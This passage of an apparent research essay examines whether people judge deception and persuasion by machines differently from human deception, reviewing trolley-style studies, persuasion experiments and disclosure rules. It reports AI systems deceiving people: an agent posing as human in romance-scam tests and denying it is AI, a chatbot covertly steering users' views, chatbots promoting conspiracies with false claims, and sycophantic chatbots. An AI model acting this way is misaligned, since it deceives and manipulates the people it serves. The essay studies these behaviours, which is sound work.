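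A lighter version is to tell participants that the study involves both kinds of agent. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis did this in the second experiment of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), a study of moral spillover, although each participant still judged only an AI or only a human. Knowing about both makes participants more likely to apply the same standard to AIs and humans, but it also makes it easier for them to guess what the researchers are looking for.

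### Differences that participants barely notice

If a third of participants don't notice whether a human or a machine is speaking, the measured difference between the two will be about a third smaller than the true one. In the footbridge study, a true gap of 13 points would shrink to about 9, and the study's power to detect it would fall from about 80% to a little over 50%. Asking participants at the end who spoke through the intercom would have shown whether this was a problem.

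Participants also have to believe the description. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told some participants that it came from an expert AI model, told others that it came from a human policy expert, and named no author to the rest. They measured persuasion rather than moral judgement, but the statistical problem is the same. The messages raised support for the policies by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval for the difference, −2.89 to +0.80).

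The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of 3 points. The result passes an equivalence test with that bound, because the 90% interval runs from about −2.6 to +0.5. But when they excluded participants who had not believed the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, and the result fails the test because the interval runs from about −3.4 to −0.2. This second analysis isn't clearly better, because it removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. It does show that a finding of equivalence can depend on whether the analysis includes people who disbelieved the label.

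It also helps to include a change that should matter, to check that the questions can detect an effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had people read articles about AI with either humanlike wording, such as "how they think", or neutral wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The Bayes factors favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their view of AI's effect on society changed. The data were more than 147,000 times as likely if there was a change as if there was none.

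That check works for views of society but not for responsibility. Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible each was for a harm. Even the articles about catastrophe produced evidence of little or no change in the rankings of users and developers, and the result for the AI was inconclusive. The study therefore did not show that an article of this kind can change these rankings, which weakens its null result for the effect of wording on responsibility.

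The deception studies are somewhat stronger on this point because their measures could detect a difference. The choice of message had a large effect on acceptability in the footbridge study, and the truth of Ken's claim affected blame. But neither result shows that participants paid attention to who was speaking.

### Effects that cancel out

Whether the deceiver is a machine or a human could affect judgments in two opposing ways and leave the average unchanged. *Number of children and maternal mental health* explains this principle with an example from China. Among employed mothers, the number of children had no significant overall association with mental health, but it was indirectly linked to anxiety and depression through family conflict. An opposing path can offset an indirect link like this one. *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health*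 interprets a null result among older adults as direct and indirect effects of unequal access to technology offsetting each other.

Doubting that a lying machine meant to deceive should make people blame it less, while believing that machines must always be accurate should make them blame it more. Joo's finding that people blame an AI more when they perceive a mind in it suggests that the first effect is real. The two effects may have cancelled out in the accidentally true version of Ken's story, where fewer people thought that the robot intended to deceive than thought the man did, yet people blamed the two about equally.

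But that pattern doesn't require a second effect. Suppose that people who saw an intention to deceive assigned 1.5 points more blame than people who didn't. A 19-percentage-point gap in perceived intention would then lower the robot's average blame by only 0.29 points. With 143 participants and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25, so Kneer would probably have missed it.

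An experiment could test whether two opposing effects cancel out by removing one of them. If the story states that both the man and the robot want to deceive the guest, doubts about intention should disappear. If people then blame the robot more than the man, those doubts had been offsetting a stricter standard for machines.

Effects can also cancel out across people, when some judge machines more harshly than humans and others judge them more leniently. The averages would match, but ratings of the machine would usually vary more, so researchers should compare the spread as well as the average. They can also compare groups chosen in advance. In the study of AI labels, there was no significant gap in the whole sample, but older people were about 3 points less persuaded by the message with the AI label than by the one with the human label.

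### Null results that nobody publishes

Readers see only the studies that researchers write up and journals publish. Suppose agent type never mattered and researchers ran 100 studies. About five would find a significant difference by chance, and if only those were published, agent type would seem to matter in every published study. Dienes notes that about half of such false positives should go in each direction.

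*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that the wider research on how people judge machines is mixed. This could be because chance results were selectively published, or because the difference between how people judge machines and humans really does vary with the story. Repeating the same stories with new participants would distinguish these explanations, because chance differences should mostly disappear, while real ones should tend to recur in the same direction.

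In research on deception, publication bias might even favour null results. A finding that people blame a lying robot as much as a lying human is surprising enough to publish, and a researcher who found a small, messy difference might have less to report. Research on persuasion offers a partial comparison. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), studies commonly find that a message persuades people less when they are told that an AI wrote it. The null result of Gallegos and colleagues went against this pattern and was still made public.

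Some studies are publicly registered before they begin, so someone could check directly for unpublished results by listing every registered experiment that compares human and machine deceivers, then asking the researchers what the unpublished ones found.

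## From judgements of imagined machines to future persuasive systems

In their 2016 paper, Stock and colleagues moved from trolley dilemmas to actual products. Most of their American participants disapproved of machine persuasion in general, but this didn't affect which messages they accepted. The researchers concluded that "prejudice" plays no role in how people assess "real persuasive systems", and saw this as encouraging for anyone who wants to build one.

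No participant had assessed a real system, though. They had read about a computer shouting over an intercom, and Guerini and colleagues had told the Italian students to suspend disbelief. Getting from those stories to real systems takes four premises:

1. The stories share the features of real systems that matter morally.
2. What people say about a persuader predicts how they react to one.
3. People who read about persuasion judge it as its targets do.
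4. These judgements stay the same as machines improve.

The best defence of the inference is that the stories don't have to resemble real systems in every respect. For example, if the stories leave out the profit motive, but people dislike a greedy chatbot as much as a greedy salesman, adding the motive would lower both ratings equally and the gap would stay at zero. A critic therefore has to show that a missing feature changes judgements of humans and machines by different amounts, or that human persuaders can't have it.

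### What the stories leave out

The voice on the intercom speaks once, to a stranger, and isn't selling anything. A real persuasive system may have data on a user's purchases, worries and politics, and may have talked to that user every day for months. It may hold millions of conversations at once for a company that profits from them, and some users may not realise that it is a machine. The students who judged the intercom voice in 2014 had also never used a chatbot like today's.

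Human persuaders can also have personal data and commercial motives. Researchers could easily write a story in which either a financial adviser or a chatbot knows a client's savings and earns a commission. A long relationship is harder to convey in a short story. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent research suggests that AI systems persuade people more easily after long and personal use. On Danaher's account of betrayal, such a relationship also creates duties of loyalty that a voice on an intercom doesn't have.

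Hidden identity causes a deeper problem, which a study of romance scams illustrates. The scammers build intimacy over weeks of texting and then steer the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 people, mostly from a university, that they would text with two strangers for a week. One was a human and the other was an AI agent, which ran mainly on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added typos and delays to seem human. Participants trusted the AI more (p = .007). When each partner suggested installing a harmless app, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human.

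Those percentages represent roughly ten and four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so the difference in compliance is only suggestive. The deception worked well. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI, accepted the denial and said after the experiment, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." In separate tests, the researchers gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When asked directly whether they were AI, the models never disclosed it.

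A human who denies being an AI is telling the truth, so the same words are a lie only when the machine says them, as with the robot's "that hurts". A closer comparison would be a human who hides something equally important, as workers in the scam compounds do when they pose as other people. One trafficking survivor told the researchers about playing a successful woman in her thirties who longed for love.

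### How persuasive machines have become

A surveillance system that shouts two or three sentences is also a poor guide to what machines can now do in a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

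| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and as part of their coaching they practised against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

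In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

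These people had signed up for a paid study and agreed to talk. A chatbot in ordinary use has fewer opportunities to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect amounts to about 1 percentage point and the open one to about 21.

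Four in ten targeted participants never encountered the covert message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about economics. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small overall effect, because the estimated effect on those who did encounter the message was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

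### Reading about a lie and being told one

The students who judged the footbridge lie knew it was a lie, but Alex, who heard it, did not. Real targets are in Alex's position, and they are bad at noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and found almost no correlation (r = .05) between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

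People may even prefer a machine that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it promoted the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. More than a quarter of the promoting chatbot's checkable claims were false, compared with about an eighth of the debunking chatbot's.

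Participants nevertheless rated the promoting chatbot as more informative (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale) and more collaborative (0.83 against 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2). They rated the two chatbots as about equally biased. The second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, gave similar results, although the debunking chatbot received higher overall ratings in one analysis that pooled all four experiments. Participants in the first two experiments may have preferred the promoting chatbot because it could agree with them, rather than because they liked falsehood. Everyone had chosen a theory they found half plausible, which the debunking chatbot had to contradict.

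These ratings aren't moral judgements, and participants gave them before the researchers told them about the false claims. They still show how much a target's view of a persuader can differ from an informed reader's. Sarkadi and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who imagined themselves as the target and those who read about strangers, but the first group only imagined being tricked, and the story told them about the trick.

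To find out how targets judge a deception morally, researchers have to deceive people, reveal the deception and then ask them about it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a procedure in which participants talk to an AI assistant about a fictional everyday problem, learn that the assistant had a hidden incentive, and rate whether that incentive is morally wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar procedure in which participants also rate the assistant's advice again after the reveal. Telling half of the participants that their adviser was human would turn either procedure into a test of whether targets judge deception by humans and machines differently.

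### What people say about a chatbot and what they do

Someone can call a guilt trip unacceptable and still give in to it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied a related gap between opinion and behaviour. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a stronger version that also said this can harm relationships.

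Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence.

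That contrast is a little too sharp, because the estimated drops in people's belief that they were in the right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to some of the effects on trust, with confidence intervals extending to about 0.2. The evidence on repairing the relationship is firmer, at least for the stronger warning, where the interval excludes any improvement above 0.09. So a lower opinion of the chatbot did not make people noticeably more willing to apologise.

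The covert persuasion experiment had similar results. Participants whose chatbot had been arguing against them found it slightly more biased and said they were less inclined to keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other participants trusted theirs, and sent about as many messages. The number of messages is weak evidence, because Velez and colleagues paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week. People who could stop without losing money might have done so.

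Moral judgements may still affect behaviour, either later or in another form, such as a complaint or a vote for stricter rules. In the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, participants who had seen the chatbot's hidden instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign, although they did not cut the conversation short.

### Whether the judgements will last

Studies found that people accept the same messages from humans and machines when few people had argued with a machine. Both the machines and their users have changed since then. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, and people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. If experience changes how people respond to a chatbot's arguments, it could also change what they think is acceptable for a chatbot to say.

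People may also come to distinguish between machines after using models that behave differently. Costello and colleagues asked four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Three mostly complied, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases.

Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about the source of a moral opinion affect whether they agree with it. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected answers to 60 dilemmas and everyday choices from people and from GPT-3.5 models. Another 230 people then guessed whether each answer came from a human or an AI, and said whether they agreed with it. In dilemmas where someone must personally cause the harm, such as the footbridge case, participants agreed more often with the AI's answers than with the humans'. Yet in every kind of scenario, they agreed less with answers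 they *believed* had come from an AI.

Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But they didn't randomly assign participants' beliefs about who wrote each answer, so participants may have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them. The researchers suggest that people who agreed with an answer may have preferred to think a human wrote it. Agreeing with a moral opinion is also different from accepting an attempt to persuade. The study gives reason to doubt that the source never matters, but it doesn't contradict the footbridge result.

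*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) noted that researchers had hardly begun to test what moral qualities people attribute to language models. The main evidence for stability is that Italian students and American online workers ranked the four messages in much the same order. Repeating the Italian study with people who use a chatbot every day would take little work, and the original questions are published.

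### Resistance, resentment and disclosure

There is little evidence that people who condemn a machine's lie as readily as a human's are equally on guard against both, since they have to notice a lie to guard against it. The dislike of emotional appeals in the trolley studies may not protect people either. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions and for making them feel they would regret not giving, and they also gave more. They showed no sign of being put off, although the AI was instructed to use facts about what a donation achieves, and people who felt convinced may have rated everything about it highly.

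Correcting false claims afterwards worked better than vigilance. In the first conspiracy experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points when another chatbot rebutted the false claims, and ended up about 6 points below where it started.

People may accept deception by a machine as readily as deception by a human in a story, yet still object when they discover it in real life. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a case in which people did object. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debating people's opinions. Some of the accounts claimed professional authority or personal trauma. Once the experiment became known, users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of users without their consent. The trolley stories contain none of these features,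 but human impostors would probably have provoked the last two objections as well, so the case doesn't show that people resent deception by machines more.

*AI-washing* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of concealment. Participants judged a firm that either used AI or didn't, and that either claimed or denied using it. Feelings of betrayal averaged 5.51 when the firm falsely denied using AI and 4.37 when its denial was true, a large difference (d = 0.85). Betrayal did not differ significantly between false and true claims of using AI. However, it already averaged 5.06 when the firm openly used AI, so more than half of the gap between the two denials may reflect dislike of the AI itself, and the rest dislike of hiding it.

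Even though people judge human and machine persuaders alike, disclosure can matter, depending on what the persuader discloses. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment the week before that rule took effect. Their chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label, and the difference passed an equivalence test with bounds set in advance. When they also disclosed the chatbot's purpose and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

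The AI label had little chance of working there, because nearly everyone already knew the source was an AI. That explanation fits less well with the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Of the participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had, yet adding an AI label made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded people. The message was a factual argument, and the researchers expect that a label could matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals.

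*Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which readers judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. How persuasive people think an argument is may differ from how much it changes their minds, which could explain part of the disagreement. No participant in these experiments learned that a friend of several weeks was an AI, which would presumably matter far more than a label at the top of a policy argument.

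Disclosure can weaken a message, but it also lets people decide whether to have the conversation at all, a choice that participants in these experiments had largely made by signing up. A disclosure of purpose is reliable only if whoever writes it is honest, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

### From what people accept to what is right

Even if people always judged humans and machines alike, deception by a machine could still be morally worse. Public judgements matter in ethics because they can reveal considerations that a theory has missed, and because people who have to live with persuasive systems should have a say in how those systems behave. But study participants can weigh only the details in the story they are given, and a story about one message leaves out how many people receive it.

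Suppose a covert message changes the vote of one person in a hundred, which is roughly the estimate from the covert persuasion experiment, although the data are also compatible with no effect on votes. The canvassers in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so one of them could change about 100 votes this way. A chatbot with 50 million users could change 500,000. Someone who rates the two messages equally wrong may be right about each message but still overlook this difference in scale, which is the most important difference between the persuaders. A campaign could in principle hire thousands of canvassers to change as many votes as the chatbot, but it would have to pay them, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist.

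Automating deception could also reduce some harms. Romance scams run by humans depend on trafficked workers, and Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one scam operation did texting that a language model could take over. A fully automated scam would need far fewer trafficked workers, though it might also reach far more victims. Asking people how much they blame a lying human and a lying machine would not settle which kind of scam is worse.

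Stock and colleagues propose that persuasive systems should adapt to each user's moral attitudes. Their example is a system meant to persuade a doctor to live more healthily. The doctor might find an emotional appeal unacceptable but welcome new medical evidence, so the system should use the evidence. The same method would have a system lie most to the people who are most tolerant of lies. But someone who accepts a lie told to Alex in an emergency has not thereby agreed to be lied to.

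The researchers also cite an older rule that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. This rule doesn't depend on how many people find a message acceptable, but it covers only what a system argues for, so a designer would need a similar rule for how it persuades.

In the cases the trolley experiments tested, the strategy mattered more than whether the speaker was a human or a machine. Among the Italian students, replacing the plain argument with the appeal to guilt changed acceptance far more than replacing the human with the machine. A designer who wants people to accept a persuasive system would probably gain more by removing its appeals to guilt than by having a human deliver them. But the students accepted the lie about as often as the honest argument, so a designer who wants to rule out lying will need to justify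 that on other grounds.
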